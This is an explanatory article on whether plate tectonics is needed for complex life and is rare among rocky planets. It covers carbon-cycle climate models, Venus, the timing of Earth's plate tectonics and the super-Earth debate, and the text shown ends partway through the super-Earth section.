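# Plate tectonics as a rare condition for complex life and a candidate Great Filter

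## The climate argument in Rare Earth

Earth's outer shell consists of large rigid plates that drift a few centimetres a year, form at some edges and sink into the planet's interior at others. Geologists call this plate tectonics and have not found it on any other planet so far. In *Rare Earth* (2000), the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee listed many conditions that a planet may have to meet before animals can live on it, including a large moon and a giant neighbour like Jupiter. They suggested that plate tectonics might be the central one.

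Their argument is that complex life needs plate tectonics, chiefly because moving plates keep the climate steady for billions of years, and that plate tectonics is rare among rocky planets. Complex life here means multicellular life with complex cells, such as animals, land plants and algae. The argument depends on both claims, because plate tectonics would rule out few planets if it were common and none if complex life didn't need it. Together the claims could help explain why nobody has seen another civilisation. That makes plate tectonics a candidate for what the economist Robin Hanson calls the Great Filter, whatever stops dead matter from becoming life that visibly spreads through space.

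Ward and Brownlee thought microbes would be widespread in the galaxy and only complex life rare. In an interview for Astronomy's *Rare Earth hypothesis* (2022), Brownlee put Earth's lifetime at about 12 billion years and guessed that its air would suit animals for only 10 or 20 per cent of that. In *Rocky Planets as Heat Engines*, a review of how planetary interiors work, Lourenço, Breuer and colleagues (2026) put the temperature range for simple life at roughly freezing point to 120 °C, while complex life thrives between 5 and 35 °C. A drift in climate that microbes would survive could therefore wipe out complex life.

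### Plates, subduction and single lids

The mantle, the thick layer of hot rock between a planet's crust and its iron core, is solid but flows over millions of years. Hot rock rises, cools near the surface and sinks again. Physicists predict whether a layer will convect in this way from its Rayleigh number, which compares the buoyancy that drives the flow with the viscosity and heat conduction that resist it. Convection begins at a Rayleigh number of around 1,000. Lourenço and colleagues estimate 4 million to 40 million for Earth's mantle, and they expect nearly all rocky planets to convect. Planets differ much more in how their cold outer shells respond.

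Earth's shell is broken into plates. Each plate carries the crust and a slice of the mantle beneath it, about 50 to 60 kilometres thick under the oceans and 100 under the continents, by Ward and Brownlee's figures. Where two plates move apart, magma rises and hardens into new ocean floor. In Iceland, where the boundary crosses land, the gap widens by about 2 centimetres a year, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Earth's Cracked Crust May Be Essential for Life* (2018). The new floor cools and grows denser as it moves away, and eventually sinks into the mantle under its own weight. This sinking is called subduction, and its pull drives the plates.

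Subduction also makes continents. Seawater seeps into the ocean floor and binds to its minerals. When the plate descends, the water escapes and lowers the melting point of the rock above. The resulting magma feeds chains of volcanoes such as the Cascades and hardens into andesite and granite, which are too light to sink and so build up as continental crust.

A planet without a global set of moving plates has a single outer shell, or lid. Mars has a stagnant lid, the stillest kind, which hardly moves sideways. EARTH Magazine's *The only Earth* describes a Martian fault that took more than 3 billion years to slip about 150 kilometres, while the San Andreas Fault in California slipped as far in 3 million years. Other lids are more active. On Jupiter's moon Io, lava erupts so often that it pushes the older crust downwards, which geophysicists call a heat-pipe regime. In a "plutonic-squishy" lid,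 magma hardens inside the crust and softens it into small shifting blocks, and dense pieces of the crust's base drip into the mantle. An episodic lid stays still for long periods and then sinks in a burst. Researchers have proposed both the squishy and the episodic lid for Venus. A planet without plates can therefore still have volcanoes and bury some of its crust, which matters a good deal for the climate argument.

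### The carbonate-silicate cycle

The young Sun was perhaps 25 per cent dimmer than today's, yet rocks laid down in water show that Earth had liquid water by 3.8 billion years ago. Much more carbon dioxide in the early air could have kept the oceans from freezing, but the gas must then have declined at about the rate at which the Sun brightened. In *A Negative Feedback Mechanism for the Long-Term Stabilization of Earth's Surface Temperature* (1981), Walker, Hays and Kasting doubted that this match was luck. They proposed that the carbonate-silicate cycle, a slow exchange of carbon between air, rock and mantle, counteracts changes in the climate.

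The cycle starts with rain. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rainwater and makes a weak acid, which attacks silicate minerals, the main constituents of most rock. With the simple mineral CaSiO₃ standing in for real silicates, the reaction is

CaSiO₃ + 2CO₂ + H₂O → Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ + SiO₂

Rivers carry the dissolved calcium and bicarbonate to the sea. There they combine into calcium carbonate, the stuff of shells and limestone, which settles on the seafloor:

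Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ → CaCO₃ + CO₂ + H₂O

One of the two molecules of carbon dioxide goes back to the air and the other stays in the rock. Adding the two steps gives the net reaction:

CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Subduction then carries some of the carbonate down into the mantle. Heat there reverses the net reaction, and volcanoes return the carbon dioxide to the air. This release, called outgassing, also includes gas from mid-ocean ridges and from rock that heats up without melting.

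Warmth speeds up weathering, the part of the cycle that removes carbon from the air. Minerals dissolve faster in warm water, and warm air carries more moisture from sea to land, so more water runs through the rock. If the planet warms, weathering removes carbon dioxide faster and the greenhouse effect weakens. If it cools, weathering slows while volcanoes keep emitting carbon dioxide, so the gas builds up again.

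### A worked example

Walker and colleagues put numbers on this. Laboratory tests on feldspar, a common silicate, together with measurements from rivers, suggested that dissolution speeds up by a factor of exp(ΔT/17.7) for a warming of ΔT kelvins. Climate models of the time added a weaker factor for runoff, exp(ΔT/60). Multiplied together, these make exp(ΔT/13.7), or between 7 and 8 per cent more weathering for each degree. The feldspar tests also showed a direct effect of carbon dioxide pressure, P. With the subscript 0 for present values, the global rate of weathering W is

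W/W₀ = (P/P₀)^0.3 × exp(ΔT/13.7)

Suppose that outgassing doubles and stays doubled. Carbon dioxide accumulates until weathering has doubled too, so the right-hand side must reach 2. Suppose also that each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the surface by 3 K. After n doublings the warming is 3n, and taking logarithms gives

0.693 = n × (0.3 × 0.693 + 3/13.7) = 0.427n

so n is 1.62. The planet settles at about 3.1 times the original carbon dioxide and 4.9 K warmer. The extra gas speeds weathering by a factor of 1.40 and the extra warmth by 1.43, which multiply to 2. If weathering ignored temperature, carbon dioxide would have to rise tenfold, with 10 K of warming, before the books balanced. If it ignored carbon dioxide as well, the gas would go on accumulating.

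The 3 K figure is more recent than the 1981 paper, whose greenhouse formula gave only 1.3 K for the first doubling. With that formula, the same experiment ends with carbon dioxide at about 4.5 times its starting level and 3.3 K of warming.

The cycle works too slowly to protect against a sudden shock. At the rate of outgassing that Walker and colleagues used, volcanoes and heated rock would take 400,000 years to double the carbon in the air and oceans. In their model, the cycle halved the cooling caused by a 25 per cent dimmer Sun, to 18 K, but the average surface temperature was still below freezing. They thought that stronger outgassing or a smaller land area on the early Earth might have made up the difference. The cycle could also end a global freeze, because ice stops nearly all weathering and so lets carbon dioxide build up in the air. At today's rate of outgassing, it would reach one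 bar, about as much gas as the whole of today's atmosphere, within 20 million years.

The exponent of 0.3 is the least certain number here. It comes from experiments on ground feldspar at 100 to 200 °C under 2 to 20 bars of carbon dioxide, and Walker and colleagues had no way to check it at natural pressures. Hakim and colleagues (2021), in *Lithologic Controls on Silicate Weathering Regimes of Temperate Planets*, cite a later attempt to infer the exponent from the past 100 million years of Earth's history. One version of that model allowed values from 0.05 to 0.95. Those extremes would change the 4.9 K in the example to 8.2 K and 2.4 K, respectively. The thermostat works in either case, but how tightly it controls temperature is unknown.

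The weathering feedback may not work at all on other planets. Hakim and colleagues found that warming can slow weathering where water stays in the rock long enough for the reactions to reach equilibrium, in which case weathering would amplify temperature changes instead of correcting them. Graham and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Carbon cycle instability for high-CO2 exoplanets*, treat it as an open question whether weathering can stabilize the climate of planets far from their star, which need a lot of carbon dioxide to have a temperate surface. These doubts apply whether or not a planet has plate tectonics.

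### Where plates enter the cycle

The weathering formula assumes a supply of carbon dioxide and a supply of rock. Plate tectonics affects both, although it does not appear in the formula.

Carbon in seafloor carbonate stays out of circulation until the carbonate is heated, and on Earth much of that heating happens through subduction. Some of the subducted carbon stays in the mantle, which is why Lourenço and colleagues count subduction as a cooling influence. Over long periods, the climate depends on how much carbon returns to the surface.

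Weathering needs a supply of fresh rock because it uses up reactive minerals. Old soils have already lost most of theirs, and they shield the bedrock beneath them. *How temperature-dependent silicate weathering acts as Earth's geological thermostat* (Brantley and colleagues, 2023) found that weathering in landscapes with such soils responds little to temperature. Colliding plates raise mountains, where erosion strips the soil away. River data in the 1981 paper suggest the size of the effect: very wet tropical mountains lose 16.4 tonnes of dissolved silica per square kilometre each year, compared with 11.4 for very wet tropical plains. If fresh minerals run short everywhere, weathering reaches a maximum rate, and a planet whose volcanoes release more carbon dioxide than weathering can then remove will keep warming.

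Ward and Brownlee describe two opposite climate outcomes for a planet without plate tectonics. In one passage, all volcanism and plate motion stop, weathering removes the remaining carbon dioxide, and Earth freezes. In the worked example, cutting outgassing to a tenth lowers equilibrium carbon dioxide to about 2 per cent of its initial level and cools the planet by 16 K, enough to bring the present average of 15 °C just below zero. In another passage, limestone stays buried, the surface runs short of calcium, and carbon dioxide rises.

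Either outcome could happen, depending on whether the gas or the rock runs out first. But the freezing case assumes that volcanoes stop along with plate tectonics, while Ward and Brownlee themselves write that most or all planets have volcanic eruptions. Climate models are needed to test whether volcanoes on a single-lid planet can keep a carbon cycle going, and the book includes none.

Ward and Brownlee also make a chemical error in the warming case. They call limestone the more important source of calcium and say that new mountains expose old limestone, whose calcium then captures more carbon dioxide. Walker and colleagues had already explained that dissolving limestone and depositing it again does not change the carbon budget. Only calcium and magnesium from silicates produce a net removal of carbon dioxide. The argument for uplift still holds, because new mountains expose fresh silicates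 too.

### Land, biodiversity and the magnetic field

Ward and Brownlee credit plate tectonics with several benefits besides its effect on climate, including dry land. If the plates stopped moving, mountains would no longer rise and erosion would wear them down, slowly at first because the crust floats on the mantle and rises as it loses weight. The sediment would fill the ocean basins and raise the sea level. The geomorphologist David Montgomery calculated for them that a shallow ocean might eventually cover the whole planet, which they expected to take tens of millions of years. Land life would drown, and sea life would decline as it lost the nutrients that rivers supply. Losing land would also warm the climate. In the 1981 model, halving the land area available for weathering would cause the same 4.9 K of warming as doubling volcanic outgassing.

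Ward and Brownlee also argued that plate tectonics creates new species. When a continent splits, a new sea separates populations, which then evolve independently. Coastlines that run north to south cross many climates, so the mix of species changes along their length, while a single supercontinent has fewer barriers and fewer habitats. Ward and Brownlee took much of this from 1970s work by James Valentine and Eldredge Moores. They argued that a planet with many kinds of animals is less likely to lose them all in a mass extinction. This makes plate tectonics helpful to animals, but not necessary.

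The argument about the magnetic field is the most tentative. Earth's field comes from liquid iron in the outer core, which churns as the core loses heat. The geophysicist Joseph Kirschvink suggested to Ward and Brownlee that without plate tectonics to cool the interior, the core would lose heat too slowly to sustain a field, and cosmic rays and the solar wind would then reach the air and the surface more easily. Ward and Brownlee hedged the conclusion: "No magnetic field, perhaps no animal life."

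Ward and Brownlee also reported an argument against their own case. Hyman Hartman and Christopher McKay proposed in 1995 that plate tectonics had delayed the appearance of animals on Earth. Oxygen builds up in the air only when dead organic matter and other substances that react with it stay buried, and plate tectonics keeps bringing them back to the surface. On a planet like Mars, where sediments lie undisturbed, oxygen might have risen much sooner. Ward and Brownlee found no fault with this reasoning, but replied that plate tectonics also recycles nutrients, which should increase photosynthesis and oxygen, "perhaps offsetting" the loss. They gave no figures for either effect, so their chapter leaves the net result open.

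### The grounds for calling plate tectonics rare

The evidence that plate tectonics is rare starts with the Solar System's mountains. Mountains elsewhere, such as the giant Martian volcano Olympus Mons, stand alone, and only Earth has long ranges like the Andes or the Himalayas. Ward and Brownlee took these ranges as a sign of subduction and concluded that only Earth has plates in the Solar System today. They then suggested that plate tectonics "may be vanishingly rare in the Universe as a whole".

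Ward and Brownlee's physical reason was that plate tectonics may need water. The geophysicist Viatcheslav Solomatov, who modelled mantle convection with Louis Moresi, told them that dry rock seemed too strong to break and sink, so a planet without water would have no subduction. Venus and Mars might once have had plates and lost them along with their oceans. Ward and Brownlee admitted that the two planets might instead have lost their water because they had no plates to regulate the climate. They also suggested that Earth might have plates because of its large moon. Ramirez (2020), in *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'*, suggests that the collision that formed the Moon may have brought much of Earth's water, so a planet without such a collision might stay too dry for plates.

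The absence of plates on three rocky neighbours is weak evidence that plate tectonics is "vanishingly rare", because it would be unsurprising whether one rocky planet in five had plates or only one in a million. All three also have dry surfaces, so if plate tectonics depends on water, we can infer little from them about planets with oceans. Ward and Brownlee acknowledged that nobody could be certain whether plates would still move if Earth were 20 per cent larger or smaller.

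Researchers have since settled into three main positions. Ward and Brownlee, and more recently the geoscientists Robert Stern and Taras Gerya, hold that complex life needs plate tectonics and that few planets have it. Others, including Bradford Foley and Andrew Smye, grant that plates help but think other processes could replace them. Lourenço and colleagues report that in Foley and Smye's models, a carbon cycle keeps running under a single lid. The most hopeful view, based on the same link between water and weak rock, is that many rocky planets with oceans probably have plates.

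## Whether complex life needs plate tectonics

To test the climate claim, researchers have modelled planets with volcanoes but no plates. The models are based on the fact that lava can also bury carbon.

### Carbon cycling under a stagnant lid

When lava erupts on a wet planet, the fresh basalt reacts with carbon dioxide to form carbonate. Later eruptions cover that layer, which sinks slowly into the crust and warms. At a depth of 10 kilometres, carbonate breaks down at about 590 °C, releasing carbon dioxide that can escape to the air through cracks. Like plates on Earth, volcanoes therefore supply fresh rock for weathering and push old carbonate down to where heat drives the gas out.

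Foley and Smye (2017), in *Carbon cycling and habitability of Earth-size stagnant lid planets*, modelled how long such a cycle could last. They tracked the mantle's heat, the magma it produced, the growth of the crust and the movement of carbon between them. They checked whether outgassing stayed high enough to prevent a global freeze and whether there was enough fresh rock to absorb the gas, but did not calculate surface temperatures. They put the minimum outgassing needed to prevent a freeze at 10 to 100 per cent of Earth's present rate, depending on the brightness of the star.

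Both conditions held for roughly 1 to 5 billion years on planets that began with 100 to 250 terawatts of radioactive heating and had between a hundredth of Earth's carbon and about the same amount as Earth. Earth probably began with 70 to 100 terawatts. A stagnant-lid planet with Earth's heat and carbon stayed within the limits for up to 1 to 2 billion years. While the volcanoes were active, most of the gas came from buried crust rather than the mantle.

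A short calculation shows why too much carbon is fatal. Each cubic metre of new magma pushes about a cubic metre of old crust past the depth where carbonate breaks down. Foley and Smye assume that a tenth of the magma erupts, that 30 per cent of the erupted rock can bind carbon dioxide, and that this part has an average molar mass of 0.055 kilograms. With a rock density of 3,300 kilograms per cubic metre, each cubic metre of magma can absorb at most

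0.1 × 0.3 × 3,300 / 0.055 = 1,800 moles of CO₂

If the old crust holds more carbon than this limit, it releases CO₂ faster than weathering can remove it. Extra volcanism doesn't help, because it speeds up release and removal equally. For a carbonated layer 10 kilometres thick around an Earth-size planet, the limit is about 10²² moles, enough for an atmosphere of 100 bars. The full simulations give a limit between 2 × 10²² and 10²³ moles, depending on the planet's heat. Estimates of Earth's total carbon also range from 10²² to 10²³ moles, so a stagnant-lid Earth might have been too hot from the start.

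Whether the modelled planets stay habitable depends heavily on how much of the basalt reacts, and new carbonate can limit the reaction by clogging the pores that let water in. If only a hundredth of the erupted rock takes up carbon, almost none of the planets stay habitable. However, Foley and Smye left out heat from the core, which would keep volcanoes active for longer.

On a planet with plate tectonics, mid-ocean ridges bring hot mantle all the way to the surface, so their volcanoes could keep erupting for more than 10 billion years, longer than those on a stagnant-lid planet. A planet with plates could also cope with more carbon, 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ moles, if land covers more than about 1 per cent of its surface. With less land, its carbon limit is about the same as a stagnant-lid planet's.

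The difference in lifetime matters because animals took a long time to appear on Earth. Genetic estimates put the first multicellular animals at about 800 million years ago, when the planet was some 3.7 billion years old. By then, Foley and Smye's stagnant-lid Earth would have been short of carbon dioxide for well over a billion years. Planets with more radioactive heat might stay habitable long enough for animals to appear, and such planets may be common. Foley and Smye cite a survey of Sun-like stars in which thorium ranged from 59 to 251 per cent of the Sun's level, and most of the stars had more than the Sun.

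### What happens when the volcanoes stop

A planet may stay unfrozen for some time after its volcanism ends. Höning, Tosi and Spohn (2019), in *Carbon cycling and interior evolution*, modelled Earth-size planets covered entirely by ocean, some with plate tectonics and some with a stagnant lid. Without land there is hardly any erosion, so only volcanoes supply fresh rock, and carbon removal slows as carbon release slows. In their stagnant-lid simulations, volcanism ended after 4 to 5 billion years.

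In the model, carbon dioxide stayed roughly constant after the last eruptions if seafloor weathering responded to the amount of the gas in the air. If weathering responded to temperature instead, it had already removed almost all the gas by about 3.5 billion years. The model's climate formula was too simple to show whether the planet would then freeze over. Foley (2019), in *Habitability of Earth-like stagnant lid planets*, studied that danger directly and, according to Höning and colleagues, found that recovery from a freeze may depend on whether carbon dioxide can still pass between the ocean and the air.

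Höning and colleagues also found that, in their model, only plate tectonics can return carbon to the mantle. A subducting plate can sink fast enough to stay cold, so some of its carbonate survives the descent. On a stagnant-lid planet, crust sinks slowly and warms on the way. If the mantle below is hot enough to melt, the carbonate breaks down long before reaching it. Carbon therefore builds up in the crust and air for as long as the volcanoes are active.

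This makes the surface temperature of a stagnant-lid planet sensitive to the starting temperature of its mantle. A difference of 100 °C at the start led to a difference of up to 50 °C at the surface after 4.5 billion years. With plates, this effect disappeared within about a billion years. It also disappeared under a stagnant lid when seafloor weathering depended on temperature. Höning and colleagues concluded that a planet needs neither land nor plates to stay habitable, although plates regulate its temperature more strongly in the long run.

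### Tectonic luck

Plate tectonics does not guarantee a stable climate either. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (Coy, Kite and Graham, 2025) simulates an Earth-size planet whose continents are discs drifting at about 4 centimetres a year. Collisions between continents renew the supply of fresh minerals, while soils elsewhere age. Each simulation ran for 4 billion years and counted as a failure if the planet's average temperature rose to 40 °C, which is too hot for most organisms with complex cells, or fell to freezing point.

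When collisions were the only source of fresh minerals, 16 per cent of the planets survived. Survival rose to 95 per cent when old soils kept about 2 per cent of their fresh rock, to represent windblown dust and slow erosion. It fell to 32 per cent when the Sun brightened over time and outgassing declined as the planet cooled. Planets with little land were especially vulnerable to a brightening Sun and to swings in outgassing, because their continents seldom collided.

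All the simulated planets had moving plates, so the study can't show how planets with a stagnant lid would fare. It suggests that the seafloor matters more than luck with collisions. Coy and colleagues first assumed a constant rate of seafloor weathering. When they let the rate rise with warmth and acidity, none of 2,000 planets failed under a steady Sun, and 97 per cent survived a brightening one. In their formulas, one degree of warming raises weathering by about 16 per cent on the seafloor, compared with 3.5 per cent in average soil on land.

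Both studies' conclusions therefore depend on how strongly seafloor weathering responds to temperature. If the response is strong, the climate can stay steady with or without plate tectonics as long as volcanoes supply fresh basalt, but if it is weak, plate tectonics is a considerable advantage. Researchers have not yet measured the response well enough to decide between these possibilities.

### Why Venus does not settle the matter

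Venus looks like a clear example of what happens without plate tectonics. It is nearly as large as Earth, and its atmosphere contains 92 bars of carbon dioxide. By Foley and Smye's conversion, that is a little under 10²² moles, close to the low estimates of Earth's total carbon. Venus may have no more carbon than Earth, but much of it is in the atmosphere instead of in rock.

Plate tectonics might not have changed that, because weathering needs water. In *Investigation of Venus' thermal history, crustal evolution, and core dynamics*, Garcia, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe a surface at about 490 °C with no liquid water and very little weathering, so volcanic carbon dioxide stays in the air. They are unsure whether a stagnant-lid carbon cycle ever operated there. Venus is also closer to the Sun than Earth is, and may have lost its water for that reason alone. It is a dry planet near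 its star, whereas the models above concern wet planets in the habitable zone, the range of orbits where surface water can stay liquid.

### The case that plates sped up evolution

A newer argument is more about the pace of evolution than about keeping the planet habitable. Stern and Gerya (2024) propose in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* that Earth had a single lid from 1.6 to 1.0 billion years ago and that modern plate tectonics developed over the following few hundred million years. Animals appeared during that change.

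Their evidence comes from rocks that form only in certain settings. Slices of ocean floor stranded on land become common from about 870 million years ago, signs of deep subduction from about 750 million, and signs of colliding continents from about 600 million. This order fits plate tectonics spreading across the globe, since an ocean must open before it can close. Rocks from the single-lid period include unusual dry magmas but few traces of new continental edges, and their magnetism suggests that the continents hardly moved relative to one another. Stern and Gerya also argue that the older, hotter mantle made ocean plates too weak to sink steadily in one piece.

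They then describe five ways plate tectonics could have sped up evolution. The best documented is the supply of nutrients. Colliding continents raised mountains, and rivers carried phosphorus from the eroding rock to the sea. The ratio of strontium-87 to strontium-86 in marine limestone climbed from about 0.7055 to 0.7095, the highest in Earth's history. Such a rise is expected if far more continental rock was washing into the oceans.

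More nutrients increased photosynthesis, and new basins buried more of the dead organic matter, which let oxygen build up. During the single-lid period, oxygen was well below the 10 to 25 per cent of today's level that early large animals needed. Hartman and McKay had instead argued that plates delayed the rise of oxygen by bringing buried matter back to the surface. Stern and Gerya also say that plates improved the climate, created and destroyed habitats faster, and kept organisms under moderate, constant pressure to adapt.

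The timing fits the diversification of animals better than their origin. If multicellular animals existed by 800 million years ago, they are about 200 million years older than the first signs of continental collision, so the great mountain ranges may have helped them diversify but came too late to explain their origin. Earlier history also fits the argument poorly. Stern and Gerya accept that there was a shorter episode of plate tectonics from 2.05 to 1.8 billion years ago, but it produced no known animals. The first great rise in oxygen began before that episode, about 2.4 billion years ago, and Stern and Gerya acknowledge that cause and effect remain partly uncertain.

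Plate tectonics could speed up evolution without being necessary for complex life. Stern and Gerya speculate that, because new species arise slowly, complex life might not have enough time to develop on a planet with a single lid. Whether there is enough time depends on how long the planet stays habitable, and therefore on its climate.

### The date plate tectonics began

Stern and Gerya call the date controversial and note that many researchers think the modern regime began much earlier, in the Archean, which ended 2.5 billion years ago. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Stern and Gerya count only a global network of plates driven by long-lasting subduction. It is also partly about how to interpret the absence of early blueschist, a rock that forms in cold subduction zones. A hotter mantle and a different ocean crust could explain that absence even if plates were subducting.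 In a 2026 review, Lourenço and colleagues, including Stern and Gerya, describe some form of plate tectonics since 2.5 billion years ago as widely accepted.

If the older date is right, plate tectonics began well over a billion years before animals appeared, so its onset did not trigger their evolution. It might still have been necessary, for example by keeping the climate stable until something else allowed animals to evolve. But Earth's history could not then show that animals would not have evolved under a single lid.

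If Stern and Gerya's date is right, the evolutionary argument gets stronger and Ward and Brownlee's climate argument gets weaker. Stern and Gerya describe the single-lid period as 600 million years of warm, stable climate, with no evidence of glaciation although the Sun was 5 to 20 per cent dimmer than now. They link the later global freezes, known as Snowball Earth, to the spread of plates, so on their account the climate became unstable when plates arrived. This is also hard to reconcile with their own list of the benefits of plate tectonics, which includes an improved climate.

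The single-lid period is an imperfect test of Foley and Smye's model. It fell when Earth was about 2.9 to 3.5 billion years old, well past the 1 to 2 billion years for which their stagnant-lid Earth had enough outgassing. Earth's lid may have been more active than a stagnant one, or the earlier plate episode may have restocked the mantle with carbon. Methane may also have added warmth. Stern and Gerya acknowledge that the warm climate still has to be reconciled with the carbon models. The period also lasted 600 million years, much less time than animals took to appear.

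The two arguments for needing plate tectonics are therefore hard to combine. If plate tectonics started late, it looks important for the rise of animals but unnecessary for the climate, at least for several hundred million years. If it started early, it may still have been necessary for the climate, but the evolutionary argument is less persuasive because the start no longer coincides with the rise of animals.

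### Land and magnetic fields without plates

Ward and Brownlee expected that if plate tectonics stopped, erosion would wear the continents down below sea level within tens of millions of years. If Stern and Gerya's dates are right, a supercontinent instead survived the whole single-lid period. But plate tectonics may have helped build that supercontinent, so its survival does not show that a planet could form continents without plates.

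Volcanoes can also raise land. The planets Foley and Smye modelled mostly erupted less than 100 cubic kilometres of lava a year, or less than 0.2 millimetres a year averaged over the whole surface. Coy and colleagues cite an erosion rate of 0.004 millimetres a year for quiet landscapes such as Sri Lanka. Even much weaker volcanism could outpace that erosion where eruptions were concentrated, although the new ground would stand above water only if the ocean were shallow enough. Algae and marine animals would not need land. Stern and Gerya argue that land is essential for technology, which is a narrower claim than that complex life needs it.

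The magnetic argument is weaker still. Venus has no detectable field from its core, yet its atmosphere is far thicker than Earth's. Garcia and colleagues report that Venus loses hydrogen ions at about the same rate as Earth, and that its total losses are negligible compared with the mass of its atmosphere. A planet of that size can evidently keep a thick atmosphere without a magnetic field. This does not prove that a field is useless, because losing hydrogen, a component of water, slowly dries a planet out.

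A planet doesn't need plates to have a magnetic field, either. Mercury has one today, and Mars had one until about 3.7 billion years ago, according to Lourenço and colleagues. Garcia and colleagues assumed that Venus had always had a stagnant lid, and 88 per cent of the histories that matched its present state still included a past magnetic field.

### A test on other planets

Astronomers could check whether the thermostat works elsewhere by measuring carbon dioxide on many temperate rocky planets. If weathering holds temperatures steady, planets that receive more starlight should have less carbon dioxide, a trend that Jacob Bean, Dorian Abbot and Eliza Kempton proposed looking for in 2017. In Höning and colleagues' simulations of planets with plates, carbon dioxide fell steeply as the star brightened if weathering responded to temperature, but changed little if weathering responded only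 to carbon dioxide.

A stagnant-lid planet could also have a working thermostat, so the trend alone would not show whether the planets had plates. Their ages might help distinguish the two cases. Foley and Smye predict that a stagnant-lid planet becomes unlikely to be habitable after a time set by its radioactive heat, and astronomers can estimate both age and heat from the star. Temperate climates on many old planets with little radioactive heat would suggest that something like plate tectonics was sustaining those climates.

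Nobody has yet been able to run the test. The James Webb Space Telescope is best suited to planets around small red stars, and Coy and colleagues note that the make-up of any atmospheres on such rocky planets is still unknown. Radiation from the young star may have stripped some of these planets of their atmospheres. For planets like Earth around stars like the Sun, they expect astronomers to need a telescope such as NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory.

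## How common plate tectonics is among rocky planets

Earth is the only rocky planet in the Solar System with a global set of moving plates. Byrne, Guimond and colleagues (2026) find in *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* that Mars, Mercury and the Moon fit the stagnant-lid pattern. All three are small. Mars, the largest, has 11 per cent of Earth's mass. Venus is harder to explain because it has 82 per cent of Earth's mass and 95 per cent of its radius.

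Maps of Venus show no network of spreading ridges and subduction trenches. Earth's surface heights cluster at two levels, the ocean floor about 4,000 metres below sea level and the continents about 800 metres above it, because Earth has two kinds of crust. Heights on Venus form a single cluster. Venus is still active, however. Some of its volcanic landscapes changed during NASA's Magellan mission in the 1990s, blocks of its lowland crust have shifted against one another, and crust seems to be sinking around some coronae, the round structures that form above rising hot rock. These movements are local and do not form a global system. Crater counts suggest that the surface is only about 750 million years old, with wide uncertainty, so Venus may have had plates before that.

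### Breaking and sinking

Plate tectonics requires a planet's outer shell to break and the pieces to sink. The shell breaks if the flowing mantle puts more stress on it than it can withstand, a limit called its yield stress. A piece sinks if it becomes denser than the mantle below.

Even on Earth, it is hard to explain how the shell breaks. Valencia, O'Connell and Sasselov (2007), in *Inevitability of Plate Tectonics on Super-Earths*, estimated that the mantle drives the plates with a stress of about 10 megapascals. Olivine, the main mineral of the upper mantle, yields at 1,000 to 5,000 megapascals. Faults can slip at a few megapascals, so plates can keep moving once faults exist, but something has to create the faults first.

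Most simulations avoid this problem by giving the shell a single yield stress or a simple rule for how it increases with depth. Meier, Bower and colleagues (2024), in *Geodynamics of super-Earth GJ 486b*, note that laboratory experiments suggest a strength of several hundred megapascals, while modellers often choose less than 200 because that produces plates. The models therefore do not predict from first principles that Earth should have plates.

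Whether a plate sinks depends on its age and its crust. Earth's ocean crust is about 7 kilometres of basalt, which is lighter than the mantle. As a plate ages, a layer of cold, dense mantle rock thickens beneath the basalt, and after about 30 million years it offsets the basalt's buoyancy, according to Lourenço and colleagues. At a depth of around 50 kilometres, the basalt turns into eclogite, which is denser than the mantle and helps pull the plate down.

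Valencia and colleagues calculated that a plate can sink only if crust makes up less than 13 per cent of its thickness at the subduction zone. They put that thickness at about 86 kilometres for Earth, which limits the crust to 11 kilometres. A hotter mantle melts more and makes thicker crust, so this condition may be harder to meet on young planets. The condition may not be strict, however, because some models of rock chemistry imply that even Earth's plates never become denser, on average, than the mantle beneath them.

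### Why Venus has no plates

The usual explanation for Venus's lack of plate tectonics is that the planet is too dry. On Earth, water in the ocean floor reduces friction on faults and weakens minerals. In experiments that Valencia and colleagues cite, heating olivine from 25 to 400 °C lowered its yield strength by 62 per cent when it was wet and 39 per cent when it was dry. Venus's mantle may also hold only a hundredth to a tenth as much water as Earth's.

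Venus's surface heat may itself hinder plate tectonics, and researchers have suggested two ways this could happen. Hot rock tends to flow instead of snapping, so the planet's outer shell may be too soft to form rigid plates. Heat also makes mineral grains grow, which can strengthen zones that earlier movement had weakened, so the shell may heal too well to break.

Another possibility is that Venus's crust is too light to sink easily into the mantle. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Venus’ light slab hinders its development of planetary-scale subduction*, modelled a slab 400 kilometres long and 150 kilometres thick tilting into the mantle over 20 million years. The slabs on Venus and the early Earth had the same size, temperature and speed, so the main difference was the composition of the crust. Venus's crust has more aluminium, which favours light minerals, and it turned into dense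 eclogite at greater depth. It was less dense than the early Earth's crust by up to 0.1 to 0.2 grams per cubic centimetre in places, and by at least 0.02 on average. For comparison, the cold centre of the slab was about 0.1 grams per cubic centimetre denser than the surrounding mantle.

This result is based on sparse data from three Soviet landers of the 1980s, which could not measure sodium effectively. One of the three samples implied a crust almost as dense as the early Earth's.

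These explanations have different implications for other planets. If Venus lacks plates because it is hot and dry, a planet with oceans and a cooler orbit would not have the same problem. A planet at any distance from its star, however, could have a crust too light to sink.

### The dispute over super-Earths

The Solar System has no rocky planet larger than Earth, so researchers rely on theory for super-Earths, rocky planets of up to about ten Earth masses. Valencia and colleagues argued that such planets would inevitably have plates. A larger planet has more internal heat, so its mantle flows faster and pulls harder on the shell. It also loses more heat through each square metre of surface, which keeps the shell thin.

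A planet of five Earth masses shows how the argument works. In slides from a 2010 talk, Valencia (2010) gives a rocky planet's radius as proportional to its mass to the power 0.26. The radius is then 5^0.26, or about 1.5 times Earth's, and gravity at the surface is 5/1.52², or about 2.2 times Earth's. The friction that locks a fault is

friction = μρgz

where μ is the friction coefficient, ρ the density of the rock, g gravity and z depth. At any given depth, faults on the larger planet are therefore about 2.2 times as strong.

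But the plate is also thinner. Valencia and colleagues assume that a planet's total heat is proportional to its mass, so the heat escaping through each square metre increases by a factor of 5/1.52², or about 2.2, as gravity does. Heat crosses the plate by conduction, at a rate equal to the rock's conductivity times the temperature difference, divided by the thickness. In their model the temperature difference hardly changes with mass, so the plate must be 2.2 times thinner, about 20 kilometres compared with Earth's average of 43. The stronger gravity and the thinner plate offset each other, so friction at the base of the plate is the same as on Earth, while the mantle drags on the plate about five times as hard.

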